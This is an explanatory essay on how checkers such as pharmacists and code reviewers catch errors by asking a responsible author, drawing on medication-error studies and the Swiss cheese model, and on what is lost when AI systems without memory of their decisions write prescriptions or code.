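# Checking AI output when there is no responsible author to ask

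## What does a checker gain by asking the author?

In many kinds of skilled work, one person makes a decision and another checks it before it takes effect. Pharmacists check doctors' prescriptions, and programmers check each other's changes to software. The *checker* is the person who receives an output and must accept, change or refuse it. The *responsible author* is the person who made the decision behind the output and can explain it, change it and answer for it. Checkers catch some errors just by reading the output, and others by asking the author a question, or *query*, before they act. AI systems now produce some of the outputs that checkers receive, and those outputs may have no responsible author, so it matters how much of the checking depended on having one.

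Suppose a doctor prescribes hydroxyzine 25 mg, four times a day, but meant hydralazine 25 mg. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit that collects reports of medication errors, often hears of this mix-up. According to ISMP's *One drug pair name that often results in confusion*, hydralazine treats high blood pressure, while hydroxyzine is an antihistamine for itching, rashes and hives that doctors also use for anxiety and poor sleep. The pharmacist can't spot the mistake from the dose, because it is normal for either drug. On DrugCentral, an online drug database, the hydroxyzine label lists 25 mg three or four times a day for itching in adults, and the hydralazine label lists an increase to 25 mg four times a day within the first week. Michael Gaunt of ISMP notes in Pharmacy Times' *Lookalike Drug Names Lead to Decades of Confusion* (2020) that both drugs come as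 10, 25, 50 and 100 mg tablets and appear next to each other in drop-down menus.

This is an *intent error*, a mistake that looks correct until someone compares the output with what the author meant. Many errors are easier to find. Any pharmacist can tell, without knowing what the doctor meant, that an order for 2,500 mg of hydroxyzine is wrong, or that an order is missing its strength.

Patient Care Online's *Top 10 Common Medication Errors* (2013) describes an intent error that reached the patient. A clinician prescribed hydralazine, 8 mg every six hours as needed, for a three-year-old boy with eczema and severe itching, when the boy needed hydroxyzine. The dose was within the range for hydralazine in a child of his weight, and the prescription didn't say what the drug was for, so the pharmacist may have had no reason to question it. The boy was back at the clinic the next day, lethargic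 and confused, with low blood pressure.

Adding "for itching" to that prescription would have made the intent error a visible one, because hydralazine does not treat itching. Whether an error is visible or an intent error therefore depends on how much the author wrote down. It also depends on the tools. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, gives the example of a prescriber who types MET 500 to order metronidazole, an antibiotic, in a system where that shortcut brings up metformin, a diabetes drug.

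Software has intent errors too. If a programmer means to delete accounts after 90 idle days but types 30, the code still runs without an error message. According to freeCodeCamp's *What Google Taught Me About Code Reviews*, Google tells its reviewers to consider whether code behaves as its author likely intended. A reviewer must know or guess the intention to judge that.

### What a query does

By asking the author, a checker learns what the author intended and gets facts the checker lacks, prompts the author to reconsider, settles who is responsible for the decision, and teaches the author something for next time. A single phone call can do all of this, as in a case from Pharmacy Times' *Do Not Be Fooled by Similar Generic Drug Names* (2006) that is the reverse of the example above.

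A pharmacist began to process a patient's prescription as hydralazine, a blood pressure medicine, because of the spelling and the directions to take four doses a day. The patient's profile listed no other blood pressure medicine, so the pharmacist asked her why she had gone to the doctor. She said she had gone for an ear infection, but the doctor had also mentioned that her blood pressure was a little high. Her answer left both hydralazine and the similarly named hydroxyzine plausible. The pharmacist called the doctor, who had meant hydroxyzine and had not noticed that he had misspelled it.

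It is worth seeing how far the pharmacist got without the doctor. The profile raised a doubt, and the patient supplied a history, but neither could settle which drug the doctor had chosen. Only he knew that. (The doubt had to come first, of course. A pharmacist who had not looked at the profile would have had nothing to ask about.)

Sometimes a correct order looks wrong because the checker is missing a fact about the patient. The hydralazine label on DrugCentral allows up to 300 mg a day for the few patients whose blood pressure resists treatment. A pharmacist who doesn't know the patient can't tell whether an order for 300 mg is a mistake or a deliberate choice for resistant blood pressure, but the doctor can usually explain it in one sentence. Asking the author helps the checker catch bad decisions and avoid wrongly changing good ones.

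Asking what the author meant is not enough when the author meant the wrong thing. *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)* notes that when a doctor picks the wrong line from a menu, the record does not show whether the doctor's hand slipped or the doctor did not know the right choice. If it was a slip, asking "did you mean hydralazine?" will fix it. But a doctor who holds a false belief will honestly answer yes to "is this what you meant?", and the error will remain. In that case it helps if the checker explains the reason for asking, because that gives the doctor something new to consider. The same paper mentions a painkiller unsuitable for an asthmatic patient that was part of an "order set", a ready-made bundle of orders for use after surgery. A doctor who signs such a bundle may never have considered the painkiller, so a call about it might prompt the first real decision anyone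 has made on it. The checker gains very little, though, if an author in a hurry says "yes, as written" without looking.

A checker may need the author's consent even when almost certain what the author meant. A California pharmacist who is almost certain that the doctor meant hydralazine still may not dispense it on that basis. California Code of Regulations' *Variation from Prescriptions* requires the prescriber's prior consent for any departure from a prescription, except the choice between equivalent products. California Code of Regulations' *Erroneous or Uncertain Prescriptions* forbids a pharmacist to dispense on a prescription with a significant error, omission or ambiguity, and requires a call to the prescriber to get the missing information. Electronic prescriptions must include a telephone number for oral confirmation, according to the lawbook of the California State Board of Pharmacy.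 Iowa is stricter about Schedule II drugs, the most tightly controlled ones that US doctors may prescribe. Under the Iowa Administrative Code (2025), a pharmacist may change the strength, quantity or directions after a documented consultation with the prescriber or the prescriber's agent, but may never change the drug, except to substitute a generic equivalent.

These rules assume that a prescriber exists and can answer the phone. They send the correction to someone with the authority to make it, so it is clear afterwards who decided on the new order. The checker must still use judgment. Even after talking to the prescriber, a California pharmacist must refuse to dispense a controlled drug if they know the prescription has no legitimate medical purpose.

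During the call, the doctor in the Saturday case told the pharmacist that in future he would write "Atarax", a brand name for hydroxyzine that is unlikely to be misread as hydralazine. A former Google programmer makes the same point about software in Communications of the ACM. Several experienced colleagues had to review every line he wrote, mainly to improve the code, but the reviews also taught him things about the company's languages and libraries that no manual contains. What authors learn from checking is easy to overlook when people count the errors it stops, because the benefit appears in later work.

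### How an author can be missing

Sometimes an AI system issues the output without a human decision, as in a pilot in Utah where an AI renews prescriptions. The checker can perhaps call the company that runs such a system, and an engineer there may explain how it works in general. But the checker can't find out what was intended for the particular patient, because nobody formed an intention. Someone may still have the power to cancel the order, so part of the ownership question can be answered even in these cases.

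In other cases, the person named on the output never saw the case. Anyone named on an output who did not make the decision behind it is a *nominal author*, such as a doctor whose name goes on every order that a system generates. Calling a nominal author is still useful, because they have the authority to open the file and make a decision now. But that is a new decision, and the nominal author knows no more about the original one than the checker does. The checker may not be able to tell that they have reached a nominal author, because a doctor who has never heard of the patient can say "Yes, that's fine" over the telephone just as a doctor who examined the patient would.

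A programmer who submits AI-written code may be able to answer only some of a reviewer's questions. They submit the code as a *pull request*, a proposed change to a software project that a reviewer checks before anyone merges it. The programmer can tell the reviewer what they asked the AI to do, but may not be able to explain why the code does it in this particular way, or why it changes a file that seems unrelated to the request.

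Sometimes the author exists but can't be reached, a problem the law has made room for since long before AI. In California, a pharmacist may refill a prescription without authorization when the prescriber is unavailable and, in the pharmacist's judgment, a gap in treatment might do significant harm. Pharmacists used to have to make every reasonable effort to contact the prescriber first, but a 2025 bill removed that duty, as University of San Diego's *California Board of Pharmacy Sunset Bill Sent to Governor for Signature* (2025) explains. The pharmacist must still tell the patient, and must inform the prescriber within a reasonable time. Under an amendment the governor signed in July 2026, the duty to inform the prescriber applies only "if a prescriber is identified", according to the text on GovBuddy's *AB 1587* (2026).

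That exception covers only refills. The pharmacist is continuing a treatment that a prescriber chose for this patient, and the prescriber hears about it afterwards and can object. When a new order is doubtful, the pharmacist usually holds the medicine and calls the prescriber again on Monday. Waiting works because the prescriber knows the answer and will eventually pick up the phone, so it doesn't help when there is no such person.

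### Why the AI may have no record of its own decision

If a checker asks the AI about a decision, the AI that answers may have no trace of it. This problem is more basic than how far to trust the AI's answers, which is a large question in itself.

The systems that matter most here are *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, using tools, with little human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, acting on the web and handing tasks to other agents among their abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a user typically states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent pursues it with tools such as a web browser, a computer interface and some form of memory. The AI model at the center of the agent plans a step, uses a tool, reads the result and plans the next step, repeating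 this loop until it has something to deliver.

While working, the model relies on what it learned in training, which is the same for every user and task, and on its *context window*, the text it can read at one time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the context window holds all the model's information about the current session, including the user's instructions, the files it has opened and its own earlier replies. If the reasons for a particular choice exist in words anywhere, they are in that text. According to Anthropic's documentation, each Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes a company blog post on this point: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

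Programmers who build products on a model face the same problem. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the interface through which other software sends text to Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, which means the software must send the whole conversation again with every request. That conversation can include replies that the programmer wrote and Claude never gave. A newer option, still in testing, stores the conversation on Anthropic's side, but a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request, so a pharmacist or reviewer with a question the next morning would be too late. Later still, the model itself may have been retired, and requests to a retired model fail.

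Developers have built ways around this. Claude Code can keep notes from one session to the next, and these may include decisions about a project that nobody could work out from the code. But the model chooses what seems worth saving, and it skips whatever it could work out again from the code, including debugging fixes. The notes stay on one machine. The software deletes old session transcripts after a set period, and a helper agent started for part of a job does not normally receive the main agent's notes, according to the same Anthropic documentation.

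If someone has kept the full transcript, a new session can read it and answer questions about it, roughly as a colleague can by reading the chart after the doctor has left. A careful colleague can be a great help. Doctors forget cases too and go back to their notes, but the doctor who wrote "hydroxyzine" can usually still say what he or she was treating, even if it isn't in the chart, and will remember the pharmacist's call the next time the choice comes up. Claude may save a user's correction in its notes, but it doesn't save something from every session. If Claude makes the same mistake twice, Anthropic advises users to write the correction into the instructions file that Claude reads at the start of each session.

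## How much does catching medication errors depend on asking the prescriber?

Pharmacists and nurses notice many errors without asking anyone, but they usually need the prescriber to correct them. They also need the prescriber's answer to learn which of their suspicions are wrong. It is hard to estimate how much of this work they could do without a prescriber, because researchers counted caught errors in places where prescribers were available and mostly answered. Their counts still show which parts of the work depend on an answer.

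### What pharmacists and nurses catch

The most detailed study of where hospitals stop medication errors is an old one, *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995). It followed adult patients on 11 units of two Boston hospitals for six months in 1993. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least once a day, asked the staff about incidents and read the patients' records. Interviewers from the same profession as the people involved then questioned them. The team found 334 errors that had injured a patient or could have done so.

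How often staff intercepted an error, meaning they stopped it before it reached the patient, depended heavily on where the error began. They intercepted 48% of doctors' ordering errors, 33% of errors in copying out the order, 34% of the pharmacy's dispensing errors, and 2% of nurses' errors in giving the drug. A companion paper from the same project, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), puts the last figure at zero.

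Several people handle a doctor's order before the patient takes the drug, but nobody checks after the nurse at the bedside. The steep fall in interceptions may therefore depend more on how many people are left to notice an error than on whether they can ask its author. Nurses made 86% of all interceptions, including 55 of the 63 intercepted ordering errors. Leape and colleagues don't separate the errors that a nurse could see in the order from those that a nurse confirmed by calling the doctor. But staff intercepted 35 of the 50 wrong doses that doctors ordered, and a nurse can often recognise a wrong dose on sight.

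Cabri, Barsegyan and colleagues (2021) had pharmacists at 11 US hospitals log the prescribing errors they stopped while checking new orders over six consecutive weeks in early 2019. The pharmacists logged 7,187 errors. The median hospital recorded 39 errors per 1,000 patient days, with rates ranging from 4 to 87. Logging was voluntary, so some of that spread probably reflects how busy the pharmacists were. Reviewers at each hospital judged that 175 of the errors could have threatened a patient's life and another 3,349 could have done serious harm.

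In one of the life-threatening cases, a prescriber who meant to lower a patient's insulin from 18 units to 16 ordered 16 units per kilogram, which came to 984 units. A pharmacist would stop that order whether a doctor or an AI had written it, because everything needed to catch this kind of error is on the screen. The correct dose was also easy to guess from the old one.

Most of the errors in the log were of types that tend to be visible in the order or the patient's chart. Wrong doses, rates and frequencies made up 32%, duplicate treatments 20% and wrong timing 13%. A mix-up like hydralazine for hydroxyzine would fall under "wrong medication ordered", which had 428 entries, and an order in the wrong patient's chart would fall under "wrong patient", which had 48. Together those two categories make up less than 7% of the total. Errors like these may be rare, or pharmacists may miss most of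 them. Cabri and colleagues did not measure the errors that pharmacists missed, so they can't tell which.

The study also counted an error only if the physician accepted the pharmacist's correction. It excluded changes pharmacists made on their own under hospital policy and advice they gave on ward rounds before an order existed. All 7,187 interceptions therefore involved a prescriber's agreement, and the log doesn't show how many a pharmacist could have made alone. Advice on ward rounds is also a form of asking the prescriber, but it leaves little record, and a pharmacist has no such conversation with a system that issues a finished order.

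Outside hospital wards, pharmacists question only a small share of prescriptions. Hooper, Adam and Kheir (2009), in *Pharmacist-documented interventions during the dispensing process in a primary health care facility*, found that pharmacists at four clinics in Qatar intercepted 0.71% of 82,800 prescriptions over three months because they suspected errors. *Pharmaceutical interventions on prescriptions in Norwegian community and hospital pharmacies* counted only interventions of possible clinical importance and found a share of 0.8% at 15 pharmacies. *Impact of Early Electronic Prescribing on Pharmacists' Clarification Calls* found that four pharmacies in Newfoundland had to make calls for 1.11% of new prescriptions. These figures count different things, so they aren't closely comparable, but they suggest that a pharmacist dispenses a hundred or so prescriptions for each one that needs a serious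 conversation. If that conversation were no longer possible, it would be easy not to notice on an ordinary day.

### Queries that leave the order unchanged

In the Qatar clinics, the prescriber agreed and changed the treatment in 53% of the interventions. The other 47% are a mixture. The pharmacists' software had one entry for advice that the prescriber approved without changing the treatment and another for advice that the prescriber rejected. Hooper and colleagues did not follow up the rejections, but they thought that some of the rejected advice was probably correct. They also don't know whether the pharmacists dispensed those prescriptions. So the 47% presumably includes real errors that the prescriber would not reconsider, as well as false alarms.

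False alarms are easier to see in data from Chiba University Hospital in Japan, which began printing patients' laboratory results on outpatient prescriptions in late 2014. According to *Usability assessment of drug-linking laboratory data listed on prescriptions for outpatients*, community pharmacists made 4 queries about laboratory results in the year before the change and 643 in the year after. Doctors changed 2 prescriptions in response in the earlier year and 132 in the later one. The extra information helped pharmacists find far more problems, but about four in five of their queries that year led to no change in the prescription.

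Suppose those pharmacists had received the same prescriptions and the same laboratory results, but had nobody to call. If they had refused every time they had a doubt, they would have blocked the 132 prescriptions that doctors went on to change. They would also have blocked 511 that the doctors let stand, and those patients would have had to wait for their medicine or go without it. If they had dispensed every time, 132 patients would have received something that their own doctor, on reflection, did not want. (The doctors were probably wrong about some of the 511, so a call does not sort good orders from bad ones perfectly.)

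Pharmacists may have to ask about a prescription for cancer tablets even when nothing looks wrong with it, because doctors often fit the schedule of these drugs to the individual patient. In *Details of oral anticancer drug prescription audits by community pharmacists*, Shibutani, Ikou and colleagues (2026) examined 384 queries to one Japanese cancer hospital. The hospital changed the prescription in 77% of cases, including all 19 with errors the researchers judged potentially lethal. But the researchers found no error in 172 of the 384. Many of the changes only allowed for leftover tablets or met a patient's request. In another 46 queries, the pharmacist wanted to confirm the start date or whether treatment should continue. Both answers depend on the doctor's plan, so a pharmacist who can't see the plan has to ask.

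How often prescribers agree with pharmacists varies widely. *Physicians' acceptance of pharmacists' interventions in daily hospital practice* reports that doctors in a Dutch university hospital accepted 71.2% of 841 suggestions that pharmacists made by telephone. *Pharmacists' Interventions on Electronic Prescriptions from Various Specialty Wards* reports that prescribers in a Malaysian hospital accepted 95.5% of nearly 12,000 interventions. A higher rate isn't necessarily better, because pharmacists who call only when they are sure will nearly always get agreement but will also let more doubtful orders through.

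False alarms are just as much of a problem when an AI writes the order, because they arise from what the checker doesn't know about the patient. But the checker can no longer settle the doubt with a quick call to the author. In the Newfoundland pharmacies, a clarification call took 9.1 minutes on average. With no author to call, someone with authority to prescribe has to review the case afresh, which may require an appointment.

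Refusing to dispense would also have a different effect if there were no prescriber to ask. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care*, a study from Saudi Arabia, reports that pharmacists usually corrected errors by contacting the doctor and occasionally refused to dispense until the doctor had reviewed the prescription. Such a refusal presses the doctor to respond and ends when they do. If nobody could respond, the patient would leave without the medicine.

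### Getting an answer

Asking can be slow even when there is a prescriber to ask. In *Pharmacy Clarification of Prescriptions Ordered in Primary Care* (Hansen, Fernald and colleagues, 2006), staff at 22 US practices logged every call from a pharmacy for two weeks. The practices logged 567 calls and resolved 62% of the problems the same day. Most of the calls concerned paperwork, such as an insurer's approval for a drug. About a third raised a clinical matter, such as a dose or an instruction, and practices resolved 69.4% of those the same day. But when a delay could prolong pain or let an illness worsen, as with antibiotics and painkillers, 34% of the problems were still unresolved at the end of the day. Staff did not record whether the prescription changed, so "resolved" may mean only that the pharmacist got an answer.

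How pharmacy staff contact the prescriber seems to affect whether a problem is resolved. Researchers who followed five independent US pharmacies for 14 days in January 2014 recorded 155 communications with doctors' offices. Telephone conversations resolved 80% of the problems and faxes resolved 55%, according to the summary in *APhA2015 Abstracts* (2015). The telephone may help because it allows follow-up questions and avoids the delay of a fax waiting to be read. But the study was small, and the staff chose which problems to phone about and which to fax, so the contact method may not explain the whole difference.

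The same researchers noted who dealt with the queries, and it was seldom the doctor. In the summary, physicians accounted for 9% of the communications. Pharmacy Times' *Communication Breakdown* reports that in the later journal article, physicians took part in 24% of the contacts and medical assistants or clerical staff in 58%. The two figures for physicians differ, but both mean that most pharmacists spoke to someone who had not made the decision. Some of those people will have asked the doctor, while others may have read the answer off the chart.

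Similarly, a pharmacist at the Japanese cancer hospital takes the calls and consults the prescribing physician only as needed. So part of "asking the prescriber" is looking something up, which a clinic could also do for an AI-written order if it kept a good record. An assistant can find a missing tablet strength in the chart, but the doctor's reason for choosing that strength is there only if the doctor wrote it down.

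Distance from the prescriber may also affect how often pharmacists raise a problem. In the Malaysian hospital, pharmacists intervened on 6.2% of electronic prescriptions from wards that had their own pharmacist and on 1.0% from wards that did not. The wards treated different kinds of patients, which may explain some of the gap. Pharmacists on the ward also see the patient and the notes, so they may intervene more because they notice more problems as well as because the doctor is nearby.

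Since April 2020, Irish doctors have been able to send prescriptions to pharmacies through a secure national email system, and pharmacists can reply with questions. Dalton, Kenny and colleagues (2026), in *Community pharmacists' views on the implementation of a national electronic prescription transfer*, surveyed pharmacists about the system in November 2020. Among those who had raised a problem by email, 81.9% said that some of their messages got no response and that they had to take further action. Only 51% agreed that they generally reached a resolution in good time. Most respondents liked the system overall, and nearly two-thirds thought it had improved communication with prescribers. However, only 13% of invited pharmacists completed the survey, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

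More than a fifth of the Irish respondents often had trouble identifying who had written an emailed prescription. In the Boston hospitals in 1993, nurses and pharmacists sometimes could not work out which physician had written a paper order that looked wrong, or could not reach that physician. Leape and colleagues attributed 17 of the 334 errors they studied to poor communication of this kind between services.

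These findings about delay and channels apply to AI only by analogy. An AI system can reply within seconds at any hour, but a fast reply doesn't help if it leaves out the reason for the original decision.

### What changed when doctors ordered by computer

Hospitals that replaced paper drug charts with computer ordering offer a closer parallel. Pontefract, Coleman and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, held four group discussions with 16 pharmacists and 11 doctors at hospitals in Birmingham and London. Both professions liked being able to see a patient's prescriptions from anywhere, but the pharmacists said they now had to raise more queries.

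One reason for these queries was that the computer systems did not let pharmacists make small corrections to an order. On a paper chart, a pharmacist would write in a missing time of day, or add that a tablet should be the slow-release kind. With the software, the pharmacist had to ask a doctor to make these changes. Pharmacists needed the prescriber's permission more than the prescriber's knowledge. A hospital could avoid many of these queries by letting pharmacists make minor changes, and it could do the same for orders that an AI wrote.

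Another reason was that the software proposed a complete default prescription when a doctor picked a drug, and doctors sometimes accepted a dose they had not intended. One doctor in Birmingham attributed 30 to 40% of the pharmacists' messages to doses that differed from the software's standard one. That is one person's impression, but both doctors and pharmacists could name drugs for which it happened. Although a doctor chose the drug in such an order, the dose arguably has no human author.

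Computers may not increase queries everywhere. In Newfoundland, pharmacists made calls about 0.66% of the prescriptions from doctors' record systems and 1.33% of the handwritten ones. *Assessment of ePrescription quality* found the opposite pattern in Sweden, where three mail-order pharmacies had to contact someone about 2.0% of new electronic prescriptions and 1.2% of the others, mainly because of the dosage and directions. The design of the software probably matters more than whether a computer is used.

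Part of the discussions concerned doctors who were asked about someone else's order. The systems showed what had changed in a patient's treatment but seldom why, and doctors did not reliably write their reasons in the notes, so a doctor reading a pharmacist's message often could not tell whether the order was a mistake or a deliberate choice. One described searching the notes without finding an answer, then changing the prescription "on the assumption that it was mis-prescribed". Others, covering a ward at night or over a weekend, left such requests for a colleague who knew the patient. In Birmingham the messages went only one way, so a doctor who had a good reason for an order could not explain it to the pharmacist by replying.

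This finding applies to AI better than any of the interception counts, because a covering doctor is in much the same position as someone whose name is on an order that an AI wrote. The Birmingham doctors either guessed, which may undo a sensible decision, or left the question for a colleague. When an AI wrote the order, there may be no such colleague. Four discussions are too few to show how often either happens, but they show how a query can reach a qualified doctor and still not get a reliable answer.

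Participants also had some ideas about what helped. Some doctors in Birmingham had begun recording why they changed a prescription, using another message function in the ordering system, and several wanted a timeline of everything that had happened to a drug. The intensive care pharmacists in London, whose notes and orders were in one system, did not raise missing reasons as a problem. Doctors preferred written messages for details, since after a ward round they may not remember whether the pharmacist said 15 or 50 milligrams.

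### When checkers don't ask

Some prescribers are easy to reach but unpleasant to talk to. ISMP, the medication safety nonprofit, has surveyed US health workers about this three times through its newsletters. ISMP's *Survey Suggests Disrespectful Behaviors Persist in Healthcare* reports the 2021 results. At least once in the past year, 35% of respondents had doubts about an order but assumed it was correct rather than deal with a particular prescriber. In the same survey, 47% had felt pressure to accept an order, dispense a product or give a drug despite worries about its safety.

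The share of respondents who said that bad experiences had changed how they handled questions about orders fell from 49% in 2003 to 44% in 2013 and 40% in 2021. It would be unwise to make much of this decline, because respondents chose to take part, and people with a bad experience may have been more likely to do so. The mix of respondents also changed: pharmacists made up 17% in 2003, 14% in 2013 and 37% in 2021. Everyone answered from memory, and "at least once in the past year" could mean one order or fifty, any of which may have been correct. The surveys show that checkers sometimes don't raise their doubts, but not how many errors reach patients as a result.

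When they wanted to avoid the prescriber, about half of the respondents had asked a colleague to help interpret an order or to say whether it was safe, and 41% had asked another professional to speak to the prescriber for them. A colleague can reasonably stand in for the prescriber in judging whether a dose is dangerous, but can only offer another guess about which drug the prescriber meant.

A legal duty to ask may not be enough to make pharmacists query every doubtful prescription. Japanese law requires them to query a prescription that is unclear or may be inappropriate, according to Otsuka, Araki and colleagues in *The importance of clinical pharmacological judgment by pharmacists for medication safety*. Yet *Survey of potentially inappropriate prescriptions for common cold symptoms in Japan* reports that pharmacists who are unsure often don't ask, because some doctors find frequent queries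 bothersome and the pharmacists want to stay on good terms with them. They are more willing to ask about safety and dosage.

An AI doesn't get angry when questioned, so this obstacle should shrink when the author is an AI, and checkers might even ask more questions. But ISMP got similar answers about prescribers with stellar clinical reputations, whom people hesitated to question out of respect. Checkers might hesitate to question a well-regarded AI system for the same reason, though this is a guess, because ISMP did not ask about AI systems.

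A pharmacist has to notice a problem with an order before asking the prescriber about it. Saad, Sweet and colleagues (2007), in *Pharmacist recognition of and adherence to medication-use policies and safety practices*, had 25 pharmacists process 50 invented orders, 16 of them unsafe, as they would real ones. The pharmacists recognised 67.3% of the safety problems and took the right action on 64.5%. By comparison, they acted correctly on 96.6% of the orders that broke the rules on which drugs the hospital stocks.

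The small gap between 67.3% and 64.5% suggests that pharmacists who saw a danger nearly always dealt with it. Most of the failures happened because a pharmacist saw nothing wrong with an unsafe order. Having an author to call would not have helped in those cases, because the pharmacist had no reason to call. Pharmacists checking AI-written orders will therefore miss some errors for the same reason they miss them now.

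Saad and colleagues named ambiguous responsibility and a sense that the issue was unimportant as the two main barriers to a correct response. People may look less carefully when they think a problem belongs to someone else, and orders without a clear author could make that worse. The evidence is thin, though, because the project team decided which barrier applied to each order without using reasons given by the pharmacists. The invented orders also came from an ordinary hospital setting, so applying the result to AI is an extrapolation.

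### When the law lets a pharmacist go ahead

California is one of many states that allow some refills without the prescriber's authorization. Most US states let a pharmacist refill a long-term medicine if an honest attempt to reach the prescriber fails, according to a memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (May 2026). Arizona and Oklahoma allow it only during a declared emergency. Utah's rule covers medicines that the patient is currently using and the pharmacy has on file, but excludes controlled drugs. The pharmacist may supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed.

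The restrictions partly replace a telephone call to the prescriber. The patient has already been taking the drug, so a dangerous mistake has had time to become apparent. The supply limit also restricts how long a wrong decision can continue, although a patient whose last supply was for 90 days could get another 90. The excluded drugs carry a high risk of misuse.

The Utah office cites these laws as a precedent for letting an AI renew prescriptions. It argues that pharmacists already decide on refills from a record of what the patient has collected, without seeing the full medical chart, so it would be odd to demand more of an AI. The argument is somewhat persuasive about the information needed. But the office admits in its memorandum that the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face, knows the patient's history at that pharmacy and may remember filling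 the prescription before.

A more important difference for a checker is that in an emergency refill the pharmacist makes the decision, and can explain it the next day to the patient or the prescriber. When an AI renews the prescription, the pharmacist receives a decision that something else has made. The emergency laws show how to limit harm when a person has to decide on little information, but they don't cover how a pharmacist should check a doubtful renewal when no prescriber can explain it.

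## Do more layers of checking make up for the missing author?

If checkers can no longer ask the author, a hospital or a software company can add more checkers, who may catch errors the others missed. Each successive check is a *layer*. More layers stop more errors, but they make up for only part of the loss, because every layer is weaker without the author's answers and successive checkers tend to miss the same errors.

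### Reason's Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered checking comes from *Human error* by James Reason (2000), a psychologist at the University of Manchester. He compares the defences of a hospital or a power station to slices of Swiss cheese. The slices include technology such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as surgeons and pilots, and procedures. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice is solid at that point. Harm occurs when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

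Reason gives two causes for the holes. *Active failures* are slips, mistakes and broken rules by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, and they usually weaken the defences only briefly. *Latent conditions* come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures. They can make errors more likely, for example through understaffing, or leave a lasting weakness in a defence, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. The exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee, but latent conditions, which may lie dormant for years, can be found and fixed before anything goes wrong. When a doctor selects hydralazine instead of hydroxyzine, the wrong click is an active failure, and the menu that lists the two drugs side by side is a latent condition.

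The idea came partly from the nuclear industry. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), the engineer John Wreathall drew the first overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub in 1987, and Reason added the holes. Wreathall was used to "defence in depth", the practice of placing several barriers between a reactor and a catastrophe. Rob Lee, who ran Australia's air safety investigations, later made the comparison with cheese.

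Critics complain that users can't tell from the picture what counts as a hole in a real workplace. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, questioned 85 people, most of them in health care policy and quality management, who said they knew the model well. About 64% took a hole to be a weakness in the defences, but only 31% recognised an active error as a hole, and only 32% saw that adding a slice would make the system safer. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that a loose picture is useful because engineers, managers and regulators can all use it to discuss an accident. That seems fair, but a hospital deciding whether to pay for a fourth check needs to know which errors that check would stop.

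Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that Reason's model is too linear. She calls it a reinvention of Heinrich's dominoes, a model from the 1930s in which each event in an accident topples the next. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, answers that Reason's model describes the opposite, because when one barrier fails, the next normally holds.

Hopkins seems right about the dominoes. Leveson's other objection, that the model assumes the barriers are independent, matters more for anyone who wants to add layers. Hopkins grants in a footnote that real barriers often aren't fully independent, but says this is not the fault of the model. Reason's article does include dependent barriers at Chernobyl, where the same operators opened holes in several slices by switching off one safety system after another. But a picture of separate slices makes it easy to forget that barriers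 can depend on each other.

The model is also of little use for prediction. Larouzee and Le Coze report that Reason conceded no experiment could refute it and said he never intended it as that kind of scientific model. Hopkins argues that prevention doesn't require prediction, and that investigators need to find the failures without which the accident would not have happened, then fix them. This is a good defence of the model as a tool for learning from accidents. However, a manager choosing between adding another pharmacist and improving access to the prescriber has to estimate how many errors each would stop, and the model contains no numbers for that.

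### What three checks could stop

To illustrate such an estimate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 wrong orders go through three checks, each of which stops 60% of the wrong orders that reach it. Suppose also that the checks are independent, meaning that a wrong order that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The first check lets 40 wrong orders through, the second 16 and the third about 6 (100 × 0.4³ = 6.4).

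To stop an error, a checker has to notice that something may be wrong and then resolve the doubt correctly, often by asking the author. Suppose each checker notices 75% of the errors and correctly resolves 80% of those. Each check then stops 60% of the errors (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6), and about 6 in 100 get through three checks (100 × 0.4³ = 6.4). If there is nobody to ask and checkers resolve only 40% of what they notice, each check stops 30% of the errors, and about 34 get through all three (100 × 0.7³ = 34.3). That is more than five times as many, even though the checkers notice the same share of errors. It would take eight of these weaker checks to do as well as the original three.

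The result depends on what checkers do when they can't settle a doubt. If they refused every order they doubted, each check would stop 75% of the errors, and fewer than 2 of the 100 would get through. But they would also refuse many correct orders, as the queries about Chiba University Hospital's prescriptions suggest.

Intent errors are a problem even when asking still works. If 20 of the 100 errors are intent errors that no check can detect, three checks cut the other 80 to about 5, leaving about 25 in total. More checks of the same kind can't bring that total below 20. In practice, a checker sometimes finds a clue to an intent error elsewhere. For example, the pharmacist noticed that a patient's profile listed no other blood pressure medicine. So an extra checker can help with these errors, but only by looking at something the others have not seen.

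Multiplying the percentages is also too optimistic when some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose each check stops 90% of 50 easy errors and 30% of 50 hard ones. The average is still 60%, but about 17 errors get through three checks instead of 6, and nearly all are hard ones. The first checker removes most of the easy errors, which leaves the later checkers mainly with the hard ones.

### Why real checks fail together

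Checkers who work from the same information often miss the same errors. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a patient who arrived at a rehabilitation facility with a tenfold error in her dose of digoxin, a heart drug. The admitting doctor correctly converted the wrong figure from milligrams to micrograms and ordered 625 micrograms instead of 62. The pharmacist overrode a warning that this exceeded the daily maximum and didn't call the doctor, although hospital policy required a call. A nurse copied the 625 onto the record used for giving drugs. The patient received ten times the intended dose and died.

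Three professionals handled that order, but the doctor and the nurse each passed on a figure they had received. If the pharmacist had called, the doctor might have reconsidered, but might also have truthfully confirmed that the figure matched the paperwork, because the mistake was made before the doctor wrote the order. Nobody reviewing the patient's medicines had checked the list of what she took at home, which gave the right number but no unit. One person comparing the order with that list would probably have been more useful than several people comparing it with the transfer papers.

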